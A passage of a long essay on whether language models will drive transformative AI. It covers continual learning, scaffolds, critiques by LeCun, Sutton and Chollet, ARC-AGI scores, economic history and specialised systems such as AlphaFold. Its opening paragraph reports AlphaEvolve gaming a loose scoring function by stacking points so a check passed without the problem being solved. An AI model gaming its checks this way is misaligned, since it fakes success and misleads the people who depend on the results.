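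The scoring function is easy to overlook because a person writes it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting carelessly written scoring functions. They asked it for shapes in which certain distances between points were equal, and their code allowed a tiny error. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which passed the check without solving the problem. Writing a scoring function that resisted such tricks took considerable human effort, and without one the search would have optimised the wrong thing.

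AlphaEvolve stores everything it learns in its database, so its language model is no better at a problem after thousands of attempts than it was at the start. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to update an open model, gpt-oss-120b, while it worked on a single problem. The method beat the previous best results on most of the problems the researchers tried, including some that AlphaEvolve had worked on, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. This suggests that changing the weights can add something that search around a fixed model misses. But the training aimed at one excellent answer to one problem, and the researchers did not try to make a model that kept its skills and moved on to the next problem.

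### Why models stop learning after release

Developers normally freeze a model's weights, or parameters, when they release it, partly to limit costs. When everyone uses the same weights, a chip can process many people's requests together. If each user had a personal copy of the Gemma 4 version with 25.2 billion parameters, each copy would take up about 50 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers can reduce the storage needed by saving only a small set of changes for each person.

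Forgetting is harder to fix. A network stores its knowledge across parameters that many skills share, so training that improves one skill can damage others. Lin, Zettlemoyer, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* by teaching a model new facts and then retesting it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts. The model learned just as much with the last method, but that method requires a network designed with such slots.

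Safety is another reason. Developers test a particular version before releasing it, and those results would be less reliable if the model changed every day. Users could also deliberately teach it bad habits.

A frozen model can't learn on the job, so it depends on its developer to teach it in advance. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Ng describes how laborious this is. To improve a model at a specialised task, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People generalise more widely from much less practice, and Ng suggests that continuous learning from feedback may be one reason.

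### Long contexts, notes and retraining

The simplest substitute for learning is to put more in the prompt. An employee's entire correspondence might fit into a context of a million tokens, and a model can pick up a new format or rule from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. But a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

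*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that the 18 models it tested also became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. This weakness has been shrinking. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding the right item among several similar ones in about a million tokens, while the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. But better retrieval doesn't answer Hassabis's objection. A person who has done a job for a year doesn't reread the year's emails each morning, because practice has turned much of that experience into skill.

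Notes last longer than a prompt and take less compute to read. Vinyals favours having a model keep files for each user and look things up, because this is more practical than changing the weights when serving very large numbers of people. Notes are also easy to inspect, correct and delete. But the model has to know what is worth writing down. Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillsBench* by giving agents written instructions for different kinds of task. Instructions written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while those the models wrote gave no average benefit. This suggests that the models could use good notes but couldn't reliably produce them, at least in early 2026.

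The third substitute is to retrain the model later on data from its use. For large models this usually means waiting for the next version, but retraining can be much faster for a narrow task. In September 2025, the software company Cursor said it was updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This is learning from experience after deployment, though every user gets the same updated model, and the measure of success, whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, is unusually simple.

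*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani, Hübotter and Agrawal, 2026) also made progress on forgetting, by using a model as its own teacher. One copy of the model sees a worked example in its prompt, and the other learns to give the same answers without seeing the example. Because the training targets come from the model itself, they disturb its other abilities less than an expert's answers would. A single model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method turns temporary information in the prompt into lasting changes in the weights, which is close to what Hassabis means by consolidation, although learning a few skills in a laboratory is far from learning through years of varied work.

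Some companies favor storing knowledge in a model's weights rather than in files. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features Engram, a start-up that wants to train a team's knowledge into a model, so that it can use what a long-serving employee would know about the company. Jessy Lin, who led the experiment on memory slots, is a co-founder of Engram. A system could also use both approaches, keeping facts that change in files and lasting skills in the weights.

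### If models write their own scaffolds

Vinyals expects future models to assemble their own tools and start their own sub-agents for each task. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, expects models to absorb today's hand-built scaffolds in about 12 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. If they are right, language models will produce some of the parts that people now build around them.

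Tests of the same model with different scaffolds partly support them. In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of visual puzzles from 31% to 54%. The scaffold has the model propose a solution, check it against the worked examples and revise it. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31, so some of the gain came from spending almost 40 times as much. In February 2026, METR found that Claude Code and Codex, the more elaborate scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to programmers, did not give Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 clearly longer time horizons than METR's own fairly simple scaffolds. So a loop with checks can help a great deal, but extra engineering on top of a basic loop may add little.

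Models can also improve a scaffold if something tests their changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent repeatedly edit its own scaffold while the model stayed fixed. They scored each version on real software bugs and built later versions from an archive of earlier ones. The success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The self-written instructions in *SkillsBench* may have done poorly because those agents wrote them without a long process of trial and selection. As in AlphaEvolve, the models of 2025 and early 2026 were better at proposing improvements than at predicting which ones would work.

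A scaffold that a model has written is still ordinary software, and some of it has to stay outside the model. In the shop example, a model could write the tests, but a computer would still have to run them to check whether the code works. Laboratory measurements and customer complaints also have to come from outside, because they supply facts that were never in the weights. But if models write most of the software, scaffolds stop being a separate field that people must advance before AI can become transformative. This weakens the claim that language models need other parts, at least as it applies to scaffolds.

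Continual learning could also arrive as a new way of training the same networks. In that case the result may still be a language model, and Hassabis's disagreement with Amodei will have been mostly about how much research was left to do. Amodei's description of powerful AI already allowed for a different architecture or several models working together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) take the last possibility further in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggesting that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. The rules for cooperation would then matter as much as the model inside each agent. The mathematics of 2026 gives some support to both the single-model and many-agent views, since a large team of agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, while most of OpenAI's October manuscripts began with a single prompt.

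A more direct test of Hassabis's position would be to give a model with frozen weights, a long context and good notes a real job for a year. If the model improved as much as a capable new employee does, that would show continual learning doesn't need a breakthrough. If it kept repeating mistakes that people had corrected months before, even with the corrections in its files, Hassabis would have a strong case that the core has to change.

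## The case that language models are the wrong foundation

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet have each argued that the language model itself is the problem, so adding better memory or tools won't fix it. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works by watching it, and Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions. Chollet thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. These are separate objections, and some have held up better than others since 2024.

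### A child's eyes against a library

LeCun's best-known argument is a sum, which he went through with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. (Gamble's fund has invested in LeCun's company.) By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allows one byte per second for each fibre:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

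LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a small child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. For example, a pretraining set of 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each comes to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. LeCun says a person would need some 400,000 years to read it all, which works out at about 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

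But a count of bytes doesn't show how much a learner can learn from them. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what they saw the second before. An hour of staring at a bedroom wall delivers about seven billion bytes and teaches almost nothing, while a physics textbook of a million bytes summarizes the results of centuries of experiments. People who are blind from birth receive none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes, yet they learn to reason about objects, places and other people's plans. Their example shows that the number of bytes through the optic nerve isn't what matters, though it doesn't show that text would be enough, because they still have touch, hearing and movement.

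LeCun has answered that repetition is useful, because a network can discover structure only where one part of the data helps to predict another. That is true, but the comparison then depends on which regularities text and video each contain. Experiments on what text-trained models know about the physical world are better evidence on that than a byte count. The calculation also applies only to text, so developers of multimodal models can accept its numbers and add more video.

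### Errors that multiply

LeCun's second objection would survive any amount of video, because it concerns the way a language model writes. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If every token has a probability e of sending the answer wrong, independently of the others, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the result is about 0.005%, or one chance in 22,000. LeCun has used this formula in lectures since at least 2023. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument.

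The formula assumes that a mistake is permanent. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong has a chance r, at each further token, of noticing and getting back on course. In a long answer, the probability of being on course at the end then settles at

P(on course) = r / (r + e)

If e is still 0.001 and r is 0.01, this is 91% however long the answer gets. The model can be slow to correct itself, since at that rate a mistake lasts 100 tokens on average. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Many tokens are almost forced, such as the second half of a long word, and the risk is concentrated in fewer real choices. If only 100 of the 10,000 tokens carried a risk of 0.001, the original formula would give about 90%.

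Models do correct their errors. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable problems had led a model to re-examine its own steps without being given examples of doing so. Today's models can finish tasks that take people a day or more, which they could not do if they made mistakes often and never recovered from them.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it gets some sign that a step was wrong and has a chance to undo it. A coding agent can read an error message and try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. LeCun's claim about acting holds up better. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he said that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences is "a very bad way to produce an action" and might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).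 He said that almost none of today's agents can make such predictions.

Alaswad and colleagues tried to test a version of this claim. They invented a game, wrote its rules in ordinary language and turned the rules into a simulator that tracks the exact state of play. Agents trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games. Language models that played from the text won 11%, lost track of the state and attempted illegal moves. The comparison was uneven, because the winning agents had practised the game and could see its exact state. The rules were also in plain text, so a coding agent could perhaps have written the simulator itself, much as Gemini 4 Argon built a simulated bin before moving a robot. The experiment is good evidence that an explicit record of the state helps, but weak evidence that language models can't use one.

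### How LeCun's alternative works

LeCun told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for more than 15 years and had essentially failed for the first ten, because he was trying to predict pixels. His example is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction, let alone the colour of each pixel in the next frame. A network that must predict a single colour for each pixel tends to average the possible falls into a blur.

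His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network first turns the current camera picture, x, into a list of numbers called an embedding. An encoder then does the same for y, which may be a later picture or a part of the present one that the trainers have hidden. A third network, the predictor, receives the first embedding and, if the system is going to act, a proposed action a. It tries to compute the second embedding:

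loss = ‖Predictor(Encoder(x), a) − Encoder(y)‖²

The loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. Because it doesn't compare pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. For example, it can omit the direction in which the pen falls but keep the fact that the pen ends up lower.

That freedom creates a problem called collapse, in which the encoder gives the same numbers for every picture. Prediction becomes trivial, so the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing. One remedy is to compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training can't adjust directly. Another adds a penalty when embeddings of different pictures vary too little, or when several of the numbers carry the same information.

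Once the predictor works, the system can plan by search. It encodes the present view and a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. A robot then carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the search. LeCun considers this kind of search fundamental to reasoning, and he calls language models' written chains of thought a very inefficient substitute.

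The clearest demonstration came from Meta in June 2025, while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. The company trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the model planned the movements of robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. The model needed very little robot data because it learned mostly from ordinary video, which includes no record of actions. However, the tasks were short and simple, and Meta's researchers connected the model to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos.

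Developers of video generators can reply to the pen example that a modern generator doesn't have to average the possible futures, because it can pick one plausible fall and draw that. *Atlas* (2026) announced such a model from World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The model learns from text, images, video and 3D data, generates up to a minute of video, and gets better with more training compute. So predicting pixels is evidently possible, but LeCun can still object that drawing irrelevant detail wastes effort, and that a convincing video may be too inaccurate to plan with. Meta's 2025 comparison gave some support to the point about effort. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan one action, while a planner that used Nvidia's video generator Cosmos took four minutes, though Cosmos was the only video generator in the comparison and an early one.

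### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its targets include industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. Its technical results are harder to judge. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle. At a conference in September, AMI's vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) noted that even some suppliers and partners of world-model companies don't know exactly what those companies are working on.

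AMI has shown that investors take the idea seriously, but it has not publicly shown a system that does a job better than one built around a language model. That isn't a failure for a company about a year old. LeCun himself said at Brown that within five years people might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that language models work well in these fields, where manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't count against his position. But the exception is a large concession, since much of AI research consists of coding and mathematics. Language models could still be central in the causal sense, by helping to design the world models that LeCun expects to replace them.

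### Learning from experience

Developers of language models often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It argues that general methods able to exploit more compute, namely search and learning, have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. In his view, language models have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens as a result of what they say can show whether they were right.

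The kinds of learner differ most clearly in what they use to correct themselves. An imitator compares its choice with a person's, just as pretraining scores each predicted token against the actual next token in the text.

Sutton's best-known method, temporal-difference learning, compares what the learner expected with what it found:

surprise = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

Here V is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives less weight to distant rewards. A chess program might estimate its chance of winning at 60%, make a move, and rate the new position at 80%. There is no reward until the game ends, so with γ at 1 the surprise is +0.2. The program raises its estimate of the earlier position and becomes more likely to make that move again. Training would penalize an imitator for the same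 move if the grandmaster in its records had played a different one, even a worse one.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Sutton developed the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect progress from human data to run out. They want agents to learn instead from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as profits or exam marks. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

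Language-model developers now do much the same thing. In reinforcement learning on code or proofs, they correct the model based on the outcome, no longer on what a person would have written. In 2025 it was reasonable to ask how much this added. Researchers at Tsinghua University found that year that pretrained models, when allowed hundreds of attempts per problem, solved at least as many problems as the same models did after reinforcement learning. This suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. That explanation is harder to believe for the Navier–Stokes proof, because a network with only pretraining seems unlikely to have produced it in any practical number of attempts.

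Sutton's objection to imitation has therefore lost much of its force. Starting from human examples can't disqualify language models, because AlphaProof also started from them. His other complaint still applies, because developers choose the tasks and rewards, and the weights stop changing when a model is released. Silver and Sutton instead describe an agent that keeps learning over months or years. The criticism about fixed weights is close to Hassabis's demand for continual learning, which a language model might yet meet.

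Sutton and LeCun also disagree with each other. LeCun has long wanted to keep reinforcement learning to a minimum, because a reward at the end of a long attempt contains so little information, and he expects most learning to come from observation. A report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society for AI researchers, partly supports Sutton's view (AAAI, 2025). Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that passively watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act. That is also a problem for LeCun's calculation about the child, since a four-year-old has spent the 16,000 hours grabbing, dropping and pushing things. V-JEPA 2 also needed the 62 hours of robot recordings before it could plan.

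### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet's objection begins with how people measure progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough data or practice can get a system to perform well at almost any known task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. A student who reaches a certain level of Portuguese after 30 lessons has learned more efficiently than one who needs 3,000, even though their exam results are the same.

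Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

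For years the results supported Chollet's view. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1. He blamed the industry's focus on language models and said OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, a remark repeated in the headline of *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). As late as 2025, the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

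The best models have now almost completed all three tests. The table combines scores from the public leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, with the like-for-like ARC-AGI-3 scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | ARC-AGI-3, notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
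| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last two columns differ only in the scaffold. With the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a change of this kind tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Such a change seems reasonable, since a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. But the adapters differ between companies, so the standard scaffold gives a fairer comparison.

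Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% soon after the benchmark appeared. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter.

Astra also learned the games efficiently, as Chollet had asked. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. ARC Prize describes these as compact symbolic world models. This counts against LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. To defend it, he would have to argue that the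 games are made of discrete symbols, the one area where he expects such models to do well.

Chollet's definition leaves room for doubt, because it also takes into account the knowledge and practice a learner had before the game. Astra had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and perhaps on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* had argued that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by how well their knowledge covered a subject. In the 2026 competition, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is far below the large models' scores, but it suggests that some of the skill doesn't require vast knowledge. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on hidden puzzles with a system that runs offline.

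Whether these results refute Chollet depends partly on what counts as a language model. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) called AI reasoning systems a new technology on a par with language models, and said that AGI still needed new ideas. By that classification, language models failed the tests, as Chollet had predicted, and reasoning systems passed them. But most people would still call GPT-6 Astra a language model. Chollet was right that larger pretrained models would not be enough, but he underestimated how far developers could get by training the same kind of network to reason.

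ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test invention, using tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Chollet's focus on invention is close to Hassabis's point about a gap in creativity.

### A survey of AI researchers

Critics of language models often cite a survey in the AAAI's March 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, and The Decoder reported it as scepticism about language models.

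The wording doesn't quite support either reading. "Current AI approaches" covers much more than language models, including methods for vision and robots. "Scaling up" means expanding those approaches without new ideas. Hassabis, who expected one or two further breakthroughs, could have answered "unlikely" while keeping language models at the core of his plans. The question was also about AGI, not transformative AI.

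The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% figure means 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues.

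Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on the same question since, so these answers are best read as opinion from early 2025. Some of the expectations behind them already look dated. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods, in which people program explicit rules of logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. But in mathematics in 2026, language models found the arguments, and symbolic software mostly checked them. METR's time horizons have also grown many times longer since the survey came out. Even so, a respondent who said "unlikely" could accept all of this and give the same answer today. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, which don't count as scaling.

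## The case that many technologies share the work

LeCun, Sutton and Chollet all think AI needs a better foundation than the language model. People who hold the fourth position doubt that AI will have a single foundation, for one of two reasons. The engineer Eric Drexler expected many different AI systems to divide the work. Economists who study electricity and computers expect AI's effects to depend also on what people have to invent and reorganise around it.

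### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would grow as a set of services. Many writers on advanced AI at the time imagined a single agent with its own goals that would become superintelligent by rewriting itself. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, translates a text and then stops. If there were enough services to cover nearly every task, together they would amount to general intelligence, even if no single service did.

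One of the services would be developing new services, and Drexler's argument for fast progress depends on it. He assumes that AI will gradually speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that machines can't yet do. Faster research can then produce better AI, which speeds up research further, across a whole industry and without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler cited programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs as early signs of this. People still had to tell those programs what kinds of design to search through, and he expected AI research to need that sort of human insight for some time.

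Drexler wrote his report between December 2016 and November 2018, before any language model could do a wide range of jobs. He saw little reason why a system that translates or designs aircraft should also be able to develop AI. Today a single model can translate a contract, write engineering software and run experiments on AI. General models have become strong even at translation, Drexler's main example. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2024) reports that human judges in the field's annual contest ranked one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best systems in most of the language pairs. Drexler correctly predicted that a translation system would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and engineering, but he expected developers to build one that used this knowledge only to translate.

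A comparison of costs helps to explain what happened. Suppose a broad model costs G to train and a further a to adapt to each task, while a separate system for each task costs S. For n tasks, the broad model is cheaper when

G + n × a < n × S, which means n > G / (S − a)

If G is $400 million, S is $5 million and a is $1 million, the broad model is cheaper beyond 100 tasks. These figures are invented, but an economy has far more than 100 tasks, and for much office work a is close to zero because a written instruction is enough. The advantage disappears when a is as large as S, which can happen if a task depends on measurements that were not in the broad model's training data, so that adapting it is as much work as starting again.

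Other parts of Drexler's account have proved more accurate. He separated the development of a system from its use, and companies still train models centrally and release versions that stay fixed. He also wrote that complex services can come from "combinations of more specialized service providers", some of which coordinate the others. This fairly describes how teams of agents work now, including the 10,000 that found the Navier–Stokes proof. However, the agents in a team are often copies of one model, so they divide the work as Drexler described, but without the variety of technologies he expected.

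### The electric motor

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). Their examples included the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Most of the value of such a technology, they argued, comes from what other industries invent to go with it. In a very simplified version of their model, the value an industry gets is

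value = z × T

where z is the quality of the general technology and T is how far the industry has developed its own uses for it. If z doubles, every improvement in T is worth twice as much, so the industry has more reason to invent. Better uses then raise demand for the general technology, which rewards its makers for improving z.

The same link can also slow progress. A hospital may not reorganise its records until diagnostic models are good enough, while a developer may not adapt its models to hospitals until enough hospitals have reorganised their records. Neither considers how its own investment would benefit the other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both sides to invest too little and too late.

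Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) shows how long a new technology can take to have a large effect. David, an economic historian, was trying to explain why companies had bought many computers without much visible effect on productivity. He found a similar delay with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

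A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. At first, owners who bought an electric motor often put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some power but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners no longer needed strong, multi-storey buildings packed around the shafts. They could build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running. David found that the spread of these smaller motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

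The delay occurred because replacing steam engines and buildings that still worked was wasteful, and because architects and engineers had to learn the new designs. Fast-growing industries tended to change first because they were building new factories anyway.

It is hard to say whether the motor was central to these changes. Factories could not have been redesigned this way without it, but much of the saving came from changes to buildings and work routines. Language models could play the same role by making many other inventions worthwhile. The economists' account is therefore compatible with language models being central in the causal sense, but it counts against the idea that better models alone will bring the gains.

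### Does organisational change set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower adoption of those products by people and institutions. One of their examples is software from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it at a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, because hospitals, courts and banks have good reason to adopt it carefully.

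Their November 2026 statement with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calls AI transformative but still argues that the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also want to reform institutions, and they call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

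People have taken up chatbots quickly. By August 2026, Google's Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis. But a firm can give every employee a chatbot and keep the same departments, approvals and deadlines, much as a factory could replace its steam engine with a motor without being rebuilt. Fast adoption is therefore weak evidence against the view that many technologies share the work.

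A better objection is that AI can help with the rebuilding, which electric motors could not. Agents can rewrite the software that connects a company's departments, and a new company can organise itself around them from the start, as the fast-growing industries did with electricity. AI laboratories have especially little reason to wait, since they build the models, write their own procedures and can change how they work without needing an outside customer first. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals, they may be wrong about these laboratories.

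Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also more about when a transformation comes than about which technology drives it. If language models did nearly all the paid work in the world by 2060, after 30 years of slow reorganisation, the two would have been right about the pace even though language models had caused the change, as enthusiasts for them expected. A field where specialised and general models now attempt some of the same work can help show whether a transformation needs a range of technologies.

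### How AlphaFold works

The best-known specialised system in science is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids in minutes or hours, according to Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

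*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made AlphaFold famous. The system starts by collecting similar chains from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one makes up for a change in the other. The network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of positions and revises it many times. It keeps the entries consistent by considering positions in groups of three, since two positions that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. The last part of the network places the atoms in space and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

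AlphaFold learned mainly from laboratory-measured protein structures and a large body of amino-acid sequences. Its main training penalty was the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atoms, whereas a language model's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the right token. Like language models, AlphaFold 2 uses attention, the transformer's central operation, in which each part of the input draws information from the others.

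In 2020, AlphaFold dominated CASP, a blind test in which researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, called the prediction problem "largely solved", but Randolph points out that this applies only to that benchmark, not to structural biology as a whole. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins.

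### Forecasting hurricanes

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has even less to do with text. When the company introduced it in June 2025, it said the model was trained on a reconstruction of past weather over the whole Earth, based on millions of observations, and on a record of the path, strength and size of nearly 5,000 tropical storms over 45 years. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere to produce 50 possible futures for a storm, up to 15 days ahead.

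A network that had to give one answer would tend to predict a middle path between the plausible ones, much as LeCun's video predictor blurred the falling pen. Alet and colleagues described a way round this in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), their paper on the method behind the model. They add random variation to the network so that each run gives a different forecast, and they train it to keep this score low:

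score = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |forecast − another forecast|

The first term pushes every forecast towards what happened, and the second rewards differences between forecasts. Over many storms, the network scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the uncertainty in the weather.

The model performed very well in 2026. Its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, Agence France-Presse reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as well, the meteorologist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Lowry's comparison covers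 only part of a season, and Atlantic hurricane activity usually peaks a few days after his cutoff. But the official forecasts are a demanding standard, because the center's forecasters can consult many models and add their own judgement.

### A general model designs proteins

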